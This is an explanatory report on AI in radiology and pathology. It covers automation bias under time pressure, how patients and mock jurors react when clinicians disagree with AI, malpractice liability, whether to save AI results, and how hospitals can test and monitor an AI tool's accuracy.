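Evidence on reading still images at night is inconclusive. In *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (2026), orthopaedists read X-rays at night without a radiologist on site. Before the hospital introduced fracture-detection software, it recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%), and afterwards it recalled 27 of 14,842 (0.18%). Missed fractures accounted for 16 of the earlier recalls and 13 of the later ones. Misses were already so rare that even a useful tool might not have produced a clear difference.

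### Ten seconds for each image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how time pressure affected the 28 participants in the pathology experiment. Participants assessed 20 images in each round, first without AI and then with it, and a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
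| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgments replaced by the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that level, sequencing may miss a mutation that affects treatment. Participants switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so this figure is not a misled rate.

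The countdown didn't make these reversals more common, but the estimates in them were further from the truth with the countdown running. That comparison is weak evidence because it rests on only 19 cases in each condition. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) also reports that participants moved closer to the AI's wrong figure in these cases when the countdown was running.

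The AI reduced the average error, but it did less well at the 25% cut-off. Participants switched correctly to the AI's side of the cut-off in 29 assessments and wrongly in 38. Some of these changes may have been ordinary variation between the two rounds.

Time pressure appeared to weaken one bias, participants' tendency to favour AI results close to their own wrong estimates. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to strengthen it. Perhaps people in a hurry took the AI's figure whether or not it resembled their own.

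Participants relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates, a measure related to diagnostic self-efficacy. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. But the countdown differed from a hospital backlog, in which a pathologist can spend more time on one slide and less on the next.

### How both views can be right

An AI does not get tired, so it can catch things that a tired reader overlooks. But a tired or hurried reader may be less able to reject the AI's mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues' results give some support to both arguments. The AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 points with it, although the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. Participants also gave the AI's figure more weight under the countdown.

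An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A rested reader assesses 1,000 images and makes 40 errors that the AI avoids, while the AI makes 60 errors that the reader avoids. When tired, the reader makes 20 more errors, all on images that the AI gets right.

| | Rested | Tired, still checking | Tired, easily misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader errors the AI could correct | 40 | 60 | 60 |
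| AI errors that could mislead the reader | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Correction rate | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Misled rate | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Net gain in correct readings | +14 | +24 | +6 |

The AI helps the tired reader more than the rested one as long as the reader still rejects most of the AI's mistakes. If the reader accepts half of those mistakes, most of the benefit disappears. The AI would help even less if the tired reader's extra errors were on images that the AI also got wrong.

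This favours using AI late in a shift to point out things a reader can check quickly, such as a possible fracture the reader hadn't looked at. Relying on AI to identify an ambiguous shadow is riskier, because the reader needs concentration to judge its answer.

### Options when a reader is unsure, tired or short of time

Before opening the AI result for an unclear image, the clinician can decide what they would do if it were positive or negative. A dermatologist who would remove the lesion either way does not need the AI result. One who would cancel a biopsy after a negative result needs to know how often the AI misses melanomas among lesions that are hard to judge. Without that figure, a biopsy or another opinion is safer.

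A colleague can examine the patient and explain their reasoning, but should see the image before hearing the AI result. In the Singapore survey, eight of the 17 radiologists wanted radiologists to settle disagreements with the AI by discussing them, while nine preferred to prioritize human judgment. Discussion takes time, so a department can reserve it for cases where a wrong answer would change treatment.

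Readers can usually leave a case that isn't urgent, such as a screening mammogram, until the next morning, but not a suspected clot in the lung. Waiting may change the decision. In the English study, readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 3.5% after 200 examinations. A woman whose doubtful mammogram is held until morning may therefore be more likely to be recalled, whether or not she has cancer.

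When a scan can't wait, the radiologist can issue a provisional report, state what is uncertain and ask a rested colleague to check it later. The evidence is stronger for letting readers take breaks when needed than for setting a fixed timetable. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the readers choose.

To find out whether tired readers have stopped checking the AI, a department needs to record the time of day and how long each reader has been working. It can reread a sample of cases from early and late in shifts. If readers accept more of the AI's false alarms after eight hours, or more often overlook disease that the AI also missed, the department has a reason to shorten shifts or arrange a second reading for cases read late in a shift.

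## Using the AI result to justify a decision

A clinician may have to explain a decision to the patient, to the doctor who requested the scan and, if something goes wrong, to a court. The clinician can mention the AI's agreement as reassurance, but if the AI disagreed, someone may ask why the clinician overruled it.

### What patients make of the AI result

Laurie Margolies, a breast radiologist in New York's Mount Sinai hospital network, uses AI as a second opinion on breast ultrasounds. She tells patients that she and the computer each examined the images and reached the same conclusion. She thinks this gives patients even more confidence, according to the Associated Press article *Will AI replace doctors who read X-rays, or just make them better* (Perrone, 2024).

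*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025), an experiment with 1,606 American adults, found no such gain. Participants imagined having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer, read one of four results, and chose between another CT scan in six months and an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed test for cancer.

| Result | Radiologist's recommendation | Participants who would follow it | Rating of the radiologist, out of 10 |
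|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | CT in six months | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI: low risk | CT in six months | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist: medium risk; AI: low risk | PET-CT now | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist: low risk; AI: medium risk | CT in six months | 47.9% | 6.82 |

The AI's agreement made almost no difference. Margolies may still be right about her own patients, since she talks to them in person, and the experiment did not measure how confident people felt about the diagnosis.

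Participants rated the radiologist lower only when the radiologist saw less risk than the AI. In that case, 52% wanted the PET-CT immediately, compared with 37% when both saw a low risk. Their choice was defensible, because the AI put the risk of cancer at 5–15% and the radiologist at 1–2%. Madanay and colleagues did not test how people react when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, so people may react the same way to any more worrying second opinion.

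Participants' views of the radiologist also depended on their general attitudes to medical care. The roughly 40% who usually preferred doing everything possible were especially likely to disagree with a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI. The 19% who preferred as little treatment as possible objected to a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI, but they were not significantly more supportive of one who recommended less.

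### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might respond to the same kind of disagreement. In the study, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. The first patient was left with brain damage and the second died. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient or their family.

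AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five versions of each case.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
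| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were harsher on a radiologist who had missed something the AI found than on one who had worked without AI. The AI's agreement alone did not significantly help the radiologist's defence. Telling participants the AI's error rate did help, though less in the lung cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests this is because people tend to think AI is always right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

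This sympathy may be misplaced. If half of the AI's positive results are right, a patient whose scan it flags has about an even chance of having a brain bleed, which is a strong reason for the radiologist to look again. The AI's error rate is a poor justification for dismissing the flag, and the radiologist still has to explain why this one looked like a false alarm.

The 1% figure is the share of all negative results that are wrong. If bleeding were rare enough, an AI could miss many of the bleeds and still be wrong in only 1% of its negative results, so the figure doesn't show that the bleed was hard to see.

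### Reading the scan twice

How the radiologist used the AI also affected mock jurors' judgments. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues ran a second experiment, giving 282 people another version of the brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

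Among participants who read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Among those who read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI result and then with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when the radiologist did not use AI, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

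The patient was no better off in the second version, because the radiologist missed the bleeding twice. Participants seem to have credited the radiologist for the extra care, or for forming a judgment before seeing the AI result. The experiment can't show which mattered, because the radiologist who read the scan twice did both.

Jurors prefer that clinicians read the image once before seeing the AI result and again afterward, but this procedure may not prevent the most errors. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI result then ignored most of its corrections.

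### What mock juries can't show

Real trials are very different from these experiments. Participants in the first study answered a single yes-or-no question, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and discuss the case. They may also have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm, which is often uncertain when a cancer was already advanced.

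Both experiments also covered only missed disease. They don't show the legal risk to a radiologist who follows a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a harmful procedure.

The results may still be useful to lawyers. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice cases settle out of court and that the rest can take years. Someone deciding whether to settle has to guess what a jury would do, with few real verdicts to go by. Experts quoted in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) see few established precedents for how AI affects malpractice liability in radiology.

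*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, in a case involving a patient's death in Alabama, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case shows how a contract can protect a developer, but it doesn't settle how a court would treat a radiologist who overruled a correct AI result.

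### Who should be liable

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers in most American states are liable if a patient is harmed while the provider is using an AI tool. He said that Utah was considering shared liability.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the US, wants to move some of the responsibility away from doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework that assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, AI developers and health care organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in AI vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such clauses can require one party to cover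 another's legal costs.

In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors the product causes.

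The argument is strongest when a doctor has no practical way to check the AI result. For example, a radiologist who must use a bone-age tool may be unable to find out why its estimate is wrong. The argument is weaker when the AI marks a spot that the radiologist can examine. The AMA's proposal also seems to do little for the radiologist in the mock-jury cases, because the AI was right and the radiologist caused the harm by overruling it.

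Shielding doctors from liability could give them less reason to check AI results, unless the law still required a reasonable check. But developers now have little reason to fix a tool's mistakes if their contracts leave doctors to pay for them.

### Whether agreement justifies a decision

Suppose a radiologist reports a chest scan as normal, the patient turns out to have cancer, and the radiologist points out that the AI found nothing either. The AI's result shows that the scan was checked, but not that it was checked well.

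The AI in the first worked example, which had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, gave a negative result on 820 of 1,000 scans. If a radiologist reported all 1,000 scans as normal without looking at them, the AI would agree 820 times. Ten of those 820 patients would have the disease, and the radiologist could truthfully tell each of the ten that the AI had agreed. So a radiologist can't show that a reading was careful by pointing out that the AI agreed with it.

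If a file contains only the radiologist's result and a matching AI result, a reader can't tell whether the radiologist formed a judgment before seeing the AI result, which is one of the conditions that make agreement good evidence. An AI result that arrived after the radiologist had signed the report, as most did in the Swiss network, played no part in the decision.

The same problem can arise between colleagues. An emergency doctor who reads "no clot, AI agrees" may think two independent readers have cleared the patient. If the radiologist looked at the AI result first, the two readings may amount to little more than one. The emergency doctor would be helped more by knowing what the radiologist saw and how certain they were.

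Agreement is still worth recording because, if a patient has a poor outcome, the record can show that the radiologist did not ignore a warning from the AI. It may also be fair to tell a worried patient that the AI agreed, as Margolies does, provided the patient doesn't take this as proof that nothing is wrong. The radiologist could add that both the AI and the radiologist can miss things, and that the patient needs to come back if a lump grows or symptoms continue.

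### Reading with the AI result on file

Radiologists may behave differently when they know that a disagreement will stay in the patient's file. An experiment published in 2023 tested this with 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. Six radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan, first without AI and then in three more sessions with AI results. The researchers had invented these results and made 12 of them wrong. They excluded one radiologist who saw through the cover story from the analysis.

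The radiologists believed that the AI results would be deleted in one session and kept in the other two. In one of those two, a box marked the area the AI had supposedly flagged as suspicious. The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, with a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
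| Unnecessary follow-up when the AI result was "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The wrong AI results affected radiologists' errors much more than the belief that the results would stay on file. Radiologists made more errors of both kinds when they believed this, but only the increase in unnecessary follow-up was statistically significant. That increase was small, about two of 40 readings (five radiologists each read eight X-rays).

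The researchers suggest that radiologists see agreeing with the AI as the safe option when its result is on record. The effect could be larger in a hospital, where a mistake has real legal consequences, but the experiment can't show that. The lower error rates with a box may not be due to the box, because that session always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times.

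If these findings hold elsewhere, deleting AI results would do little to stop radiologists from following wrong ones. Even when the radiologists expected the AI results to be deleted, they missed about ten times as many of these cancers as they had without AI.

### Whether to save AI results

Breast radiologists disagree about whether to save AI results with the images in PACS, the archive where hospitals store scans. Three discussed the question in October 2026 on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026).

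Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital said that her department does not save the results of its ultrasound AI. The software analyzes only the current images, so it may recommend a biopsy of a mass that she knows has been stable for a year. If the department saved every result, she said, radiologists would have to justify each disagreement in their reports, and patients could be confused. She added that whether to save results may depend on the tool.

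Amy Patel of Liberty Hospital in Missouri said her facility saves the AI results, partly to audit the software. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh also favoured keeping them, because developers change their algorithms often. Running an old scan through the current version may give a different result, so a hospital that hasn't saved the original result can't prove what the radiologist saw.

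Berg's argument is persuasive because, without the original AI results, a patient could not show that the radiologist had dismissed a correct warning, and a radiologist could not show that the AI had given no warning. A hospital would also struggle to find out how often its radiologists were right to overrule the AI.

A hospital can save an AI result without displaying it prominently to patients or writing about it in every report. It could store the result, the software version and when the radiologist opened the result, and ask for a written explanation only when a disagreement could change the patient's care. That would address some of Bahl's concerns, although a lawyer could still ask about a saved disagreement that the radiologist had not explained.

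The European Society of Breast Imaging advises that radiologists may overrule the AI without explaining why in the report. This is reasonable for a tool that marks most mammograms, since explaining every rejected mark would take longer than reading the images. It is less reasonable when alerts are rare. In the German screening study, readers rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts among 260,739 women. At one minute each, explaining these rejections would have taken about 19 hours in total across 12 sites over a year and a half.

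### Writing down a disagreement

A useful note gives the evidence for overruling the AI as well as the fact that the radiologist did so. Here is an invented example for a breast ultrasound like the ones Bahl described:

> There is a smooth oval mass, 8 × 5 mm, in the upper outer area of the left breast. It was the same size and shape on ultrasound 6 and 12 months ago. The initial reading, before the AI result, was probably benign. The AI result (version 4.2) was suspicious, with biopsy advised. A second look after the AI result showed a smooth edge on both views and no shadow behind the mass. The AI analysed today's images only. No biopsy is planned now. The ultrasound will be repeated in 12 months, or sooner if the patient notices a change.

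Another radiologist can check most of this note by measuring the mass, comparing it with the two older scans and looking at its edge. The note also gives a specific reason why the AI might have disagreed, which is that it did not have the older scans. If the mass has grown at the next visit, the radiologist will know that the main reason for rejecting the AI's advice no longer applies.

By contrast, a note that reads "AI result reviewed, radiologist disagrees" proves that the radiologist knew about the warning but gives no evidence for rejecting it. Such a note could make the radiologist's position worse if the mass turns out to be cancer.

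Even the fuller note can't prove that the decision was right, because some cancers grow slowly and may look unchanged after a year. Its value also depends on how well the radiologist read the images. If the software automatically inserts "second look after AI result" into every report, the phrase is not evidence that a second look took place. Records of when the radiologist opened the images and the AI result would help to show whether it did.

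Bernstein and colleagues didn't test a written explanation in either of their experiments, so it is unclear how much one would influence a jury. The best reason to write one is that it makes the radiologist state what they can see. A radiologist who can't name any evidence against an AI flag may realise that the patient needs another test.

### Tests ordered for legal protection

A follow-up test is defensive if the clinician orders it mainly to avoid blame and would not have ordered it on the medical evidence alone. Bernstein told Bettelheim that radiologists who worry about disagreeing with AI might order more of these tests, which would raise costs and make patients anxious. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both jury studies, described the radiologist's position to Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

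Patients add to this pressure. In the experiment by Madanay and colleagues, radiologists lost approval when they recommended less testing than the AI, but not when they recommended more. A radiologist who wants to avoid complaints and lawsuits therefore has a reason to order the test whenever the AI flags something.

In screening, this could affect many people. At the Norwegian cancer rate, the AI in the first worked example would flag about 105 women in every 1,000, nearly all of them without cancer. If radiologists recalled every flagged woman, they would recall more than three times as many women as the Norwegian programme does. Some of these women would have biopsies as well as more imaging.

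A test that follows an AI flag can be good care rather than defensive medicine. In the German programme, more than a third of the women recalled after a reader accepted a safety-net alert had cancer. Whether a test is defensive depends on what the radiologist saw when they looked at the images again.

Defensive tests are hard to count because few doctors would describe their own tests that way. One sign would be an increase in follow-up tests after AI flags without an increase in diagnoses, especially if it began when the hospital started saving AI results. With a more accurate AI, by contrast, a larger share of the follow-up tests could find disease.

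Radiologists can also protect themselves by rechecking every AI result, which takes time but doesn't require extra tests. Perrone predicted in 2024 that they would keep doing this while liability remained unsettled, and that it would probably cancel out much of the reduction in workload expected from AI. A second look at the image is still usually cheaper than a scan or a biopsy, and the patient doesn't have to wait for the result.

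## Testing whether the AI is accurate

Whether an AI result is worth rechecking depends on how often the AI is wrong, and many clinicians don't know their tool's error rate. They judge the tool by how often it matches their own readings and by the mistakes they remember.

### How clinicians judge a tool

After four years of daily use, one of the Thai radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed still asked, "Approximately how accurate is this model, and how much can I trust it?" Another said that an AI that keeps misreading the same obvious things feels unreliable. Such mistakes are easy to remember but fairly harmless, because the radiologist recognises them at once. When the AI and the radiologist both overlook disease, the radiologist doesn't know that there was a mistake to remember.

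A radiologist's own experience would be too small a sample to measure the AI's accuracy, even if they learned the truth about every scan. In the American study of lung clots, the median radiologist read about 65 scans for clots a year, and six or seven of them showed one. A reasonably precise estimate of the AI's sensitivity takes about 138 scans that show a clot, which would take that radiologist about 20 years to read.

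For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in spring 2024 about how their departments check AI. Ten said they were not monitoring it, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Departments usually evaluated a tool by comparing its past results with the radiologists' reports, which they treated as correct. Chow and colleagues invited 36 people with experience of AI or an interest in it, and 20 declined or did not reply, so checks may have been rarer elsewhere. More hospitals now use AI routinely, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from September 2026, still describes monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

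Some reading software has a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that "you often click the errors rather than the normals", and another said some colleagues don't have time to click. Even if everyone clicked every time, the department would learn only how often its radiologists agree with the AI, not how often the AI is correct.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

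The scans in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* show that an agreement rate can reveal little about accuracy. The table gives the results per 1,000 scans.

| | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist positive | 89 | 16 | 105 |
| Radiologist negative | 17 | 878 | 895 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The AI and the radiologists agreed on 96.7% of scans, largely because most patients had no clot. Software that never flagged anything would have agreed with the radiologists on 89.5%. In Norwegian breast screening, which recalls 3.2% of women, such software would match the programme's decision 96.8% of the time but would find no cancers.

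Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the AI and the radiologist would match if each gave the same number of positive results but assigned them to cases at random. Here it is 0.106 × 0.105 + 0.894 × 0.895, or about 0.81, which makes kappa about 0.83. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the software that never flags anything would score 0. But kappa doesn't measure whether the results are correct either, so an AI and a radiologist who made exactly the same mistakes would have a kappa of 1.

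Calculating sensitivity requires deciding which patients had a clot, and the table is equally consistent with the radiologists always being right and with the AI always being right. The AI found 89 of 105 clots (a sensitivity of 85%) if the radiologists were always right, while the radiologists found 89 of 106 (84%) if the AI was.

Neither calculation includes clots that both missed. If 1% of the 878 scans that both called negative, or about nine, contained a clot, there would be 114 clots in total and the AI's sensitivity would be 78%. The 1% is hypothetical, but it shows how much a few shared misses can matter when the disease is uncommon. The follow-up scans can't provide the real figure, because fewer than 4% of patients had one within 30 days.

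### When the AI has influenced the report

The radiologists in that study could see the AI result before they signed their reports, so the reports are not an independent check on the AI. If a radiologist accepts a false alarm, the report records a clot and the false alarm counts as a correct detection. If the AI misses a clot and the radiologist dismisses it because of the AI result, the report records a normal scan and the miss counts as a correct negative.

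Suppose that radiologists reading alone would have found clots on 24 of the scans that the AI called negative, but left eight of those clots out of their reports after seeing the AI's result. The AI would have found 89 of 113 clots (79%) when measured against the unaided readings, and 89 of 105 (85%) when measured against the reports. The second figure would be higher because the AI's wrong results had led the radiologists to leave out clots that it had missed.

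The same problem can make an AI appear to improve over time. Radiologists at these hospitals went from rejecting about 30% of the AI's positive results to rejecting 12%. An audit that treated their reports as the truth would have shown the share of correct positive results rising from about 70% to 88%, even if the software had not changed.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* judged the AI against the pathologists' final diagnosis, which they made with the AI's help. By that standard, 77–83% of the AI's negative results were correct when pathologists consulted it as a second reader, and 87–100% were correct when they had it from the start. We would expect this difference if seeing the AI result earlier pulls the diagnosis towards it. It isn't proof, because the study required further review of discrepant cases only in the second-reader phase, and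 most of the AI's misses in both phases were in a borderline category on which pathologists often disagree.

### What a fair test needs

A hospital has to decide which scans to include in the test before anyone looks at the results. It could include every CT scan for a suspected lung clot from March and April, even those the software failed to process. Interesting cases that radiologists have saved show what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, but not how often it makes them.

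The sample also needs enough patients on whom the AI may do worse. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* reports that software for detecting bleeding in the brain was less effective in patients with implanted devices such as shunts, mainly because metal distorts the image. In *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, two commercial CT tools missed 13–14% of lung nodules, most of them faint and hazy. According to that study, up to 34% of such nodules are malignant if they persist, compared with 7% of solid ones. A hospital that knew only the tools' overall sensitivity of 86–87% would not know that they were weakest on the nodules more likely to be malignant.

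Radiologists need to read the scans without the AI, which is easiest to arrange before the hospital starts using it. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* describes silent deployment, in which the software runs in the live system but its results stay hidden from clinicians, so they can't influence the radiologists' reports. Patients don't benefit from the AI during the trial, but its errors can't harm them either. Once the tool is in use, the hospital has to withhold the AI result for some scans or ask other radiologists to reread them without the AI.

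The reference standard has to be independent of both the reader and the AI. For a chest X-ray, that could be a CT scan. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compared an AI tool's results with CT scans taken within 14 days of the X-ray, or within two days for conditions that change quickly, such as a collapsed lung. It counted only abnormalities that reviewers could also see on the X-ray, so the AI was not marked wrong for missing those that weren't visible. The results still varied between hospitals in two countries.

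Using CT to check the AI has a drawback, because doctors don't order CT scans at random. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, which also used CT, acknowledges that its sample contained more abnormal and complex cases as a result, so its findings may not apply to outpatients. CT is already the standard test for suspected lung clots, so a hospital testing the AI on those scans would need specialists to reread them without seeing the AI result or the original report, and to check what later happened to the patients.

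Finally, someone has to check agreements as well as disagreements. Suppose specialists review only the 33 disagreements in the table and decide that nine of the 17 clots reported only by the AI were real, as were ten of the 16 reported only by the radiologist. If the hospital assumes that every agreement was correct, the AI's sensitivity is 91% and the radiologists' is 92%. If both had also missed nine other clots, the true figures would be 84% and 85%. The review would still correctly show that the two were about equally good at finding clots, but it would overestimate the sensitivity of both.

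Checking disagreements in only one direction favors the AI. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* scored an AI against radiology reports, then examined 11 cases in which the patient had also had a CT scan and the AI had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention. This was useful for finding fractures that the reports had left out, but it could only improve the AI's score, because it did not look for fractures that the AI had missed.

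A high rate of disagreement can also be hard to interpret. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* reports that 52.3% of AI results completely disagreed with reports that radiologists had reviewed and another 31.7% partly disagreed, and it presents this as evidence of poor performance. Rates that high are a good reason for caution. However, the comparison combined detection, type and size, and the study was not designed to measure sensitivity or specificity, so a hospital can't use these percentages to work out how many nodules the tool would miss.

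### How many cases a test takes

The number of patients with the disease that a test needs depends on the expected sensitivity (*s*) and the acceptable margin of error (*d*):

**cases with disease = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²**

The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Margin of error | Cases with disease | Scans needed if 10% show disease | Scans needed if 6 in 1,000 show disease |
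|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 5,800 |
| 5 points | 138 | 1,400 | 23,000 |
| 3 points | 384 | 3,800 | 64,000 |

A hospital could collect 1,400 scans for suspected lung clots in a few months or a few years, depending on its size. Few hospitals could collect 23,000 screening mammograms and follow all the women for two years. Specificity is much easier to measure, since 1,400 scans would include about 1,260 without a clot, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within two points.

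These numbers apply to each question separately. To measure the AI's sensitivity for faint nodules to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 138 faint nodules, however many solid ones it already has.

A hospital can save work by taking 138 known positives from its archive and adding a sample of negatives. But if staff find the positives by searching old reports, the sample will contain only disease that a radiologist noticed. Adding cases that were found later, through a biopsy or another scan, makes the test more relevant to a tool meant to catch disease that radiologists miss.

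### Five pilots at an American hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is a study of 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools in 2019. The tools estimated bone age, outlined brain tumours, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and assessed mammograms and breast ultrasounds. All five had performed well in published tests, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them on its own images.

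Some failures were obvious, such as the outline of a brain tumour that one manager complained took "half the scalp with it". Others were harder to judge. The managers compared the bone-age tool with the average opinion of two children's radiologists, and when the results differed, they could not tell who was wrong. One manager admitted to having "no idea how good" the hospital's own experts were.

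This led the managers to question the "ground truth" behind the published accuracy figures, meaning the labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test an AI. For the bone-age, brain tumour and chest tools, the labels came from experts' opinions. Lebovitz and colleagues describe managers' dismay that the radiologists compared with the mammography tool had worked without a woman's earlier images, which radiologists normally consult. Developers had left these images out to make the comparison fair. Lebovitz and colleagues argue more broadly that a label records an expert's conclusion but not how experts deal with uncertainty, for example by comparing older scans or asking a colleague.

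That is a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure, but the hospital's pilots had the same weakness. The mammography tool's published accuracy was measured against biopsies, while the pilot compared the tool with one radiologist's diagnoses. Because that is a weaker reference standard, a disappointing pilot result doesn't prove that the published figure was wrong. One manager also pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover whether a negative breast result was a mistake, while the ultrasound pilot followed patients for three months.

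The hospital continued with three of the tools. Managers thought the existing methods for bone age and brain tumours were so uncertain that even an imperfect tool might help. They tolerated errors from the chest tool because it only changed the order of the worklist, and a radiologist would still read every image. They were less willing to accept unexplained errors from the two breast tools, which offered a diagnosis. The accuracy a hospital should demand therefore depends on what the tool will do, and hospitals can more easily set that level honestly before they see the results.

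### What professional bodies recommend

In Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology (ACR) says that AI doesn't necessarily work in a practice as it did in testing before sale. At its 2026 annual meeting, the ACR approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a formal guidance document. According to the ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), practices should test a tool locally before using it, record which version they have, watch for declining performance and define "stop rules" for switching it off.

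The resolution put to the American College of Radiology's council adds that practices should agree on acceptable performance before the test and log when readers accept or overrule the AI. It sets no minimum number of scans and does not specify a reference standard, so small practices can adapt the guidance to their resources. But a practice could also follow it by comparing 50 AI results with 50 reports written with the AI's help.

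The college also gives a badge to radiology sites that attest to having good AI procedures, including testing and monitoring, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*. The badge is therefore evidence that a site has committed to testing, but a clinician would still need to ask for the results.

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends testing a tool on the hospital's past images, then running a limited trial before full use. In *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, the European Society of Radiology says hospitals should collect performance data through dedicated staff and partly automated systems, so that the work doesn't depend on individual doctors volunteering.

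### Monitoring a tool in use

An AI that passed a local test can become less accurate when the hospital buys a new scanner, changes how it takes images or starts seeing different patients. A software update can also change the AI's results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises departments to decide in advance which events, such as a major update, will trigger a new assessment.

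Mayo Clinic has volunteer radiologists try each of its own AI tools in their normal work before fully introducing it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic then monitors 17 such tools, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts showed that two had stopped running. One had stopped because staff had changed the description of a type of MRI scan and the images no longer reached the software.

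Faults like these are common enough to justify the counting, which takes little work. But a tool can run on every scan and still be wrong. For three of the tools that outline organs or vessels, Cook and colleagues also compare the AI's outlines with the versions staff have corrected. This comes closer to testing accuracy, although staff who start from the AI's outline may leave its smaller errors in place. Most of Mayo's tools measure or process images, so its experience offers little guidance on monitoring for missed disease.

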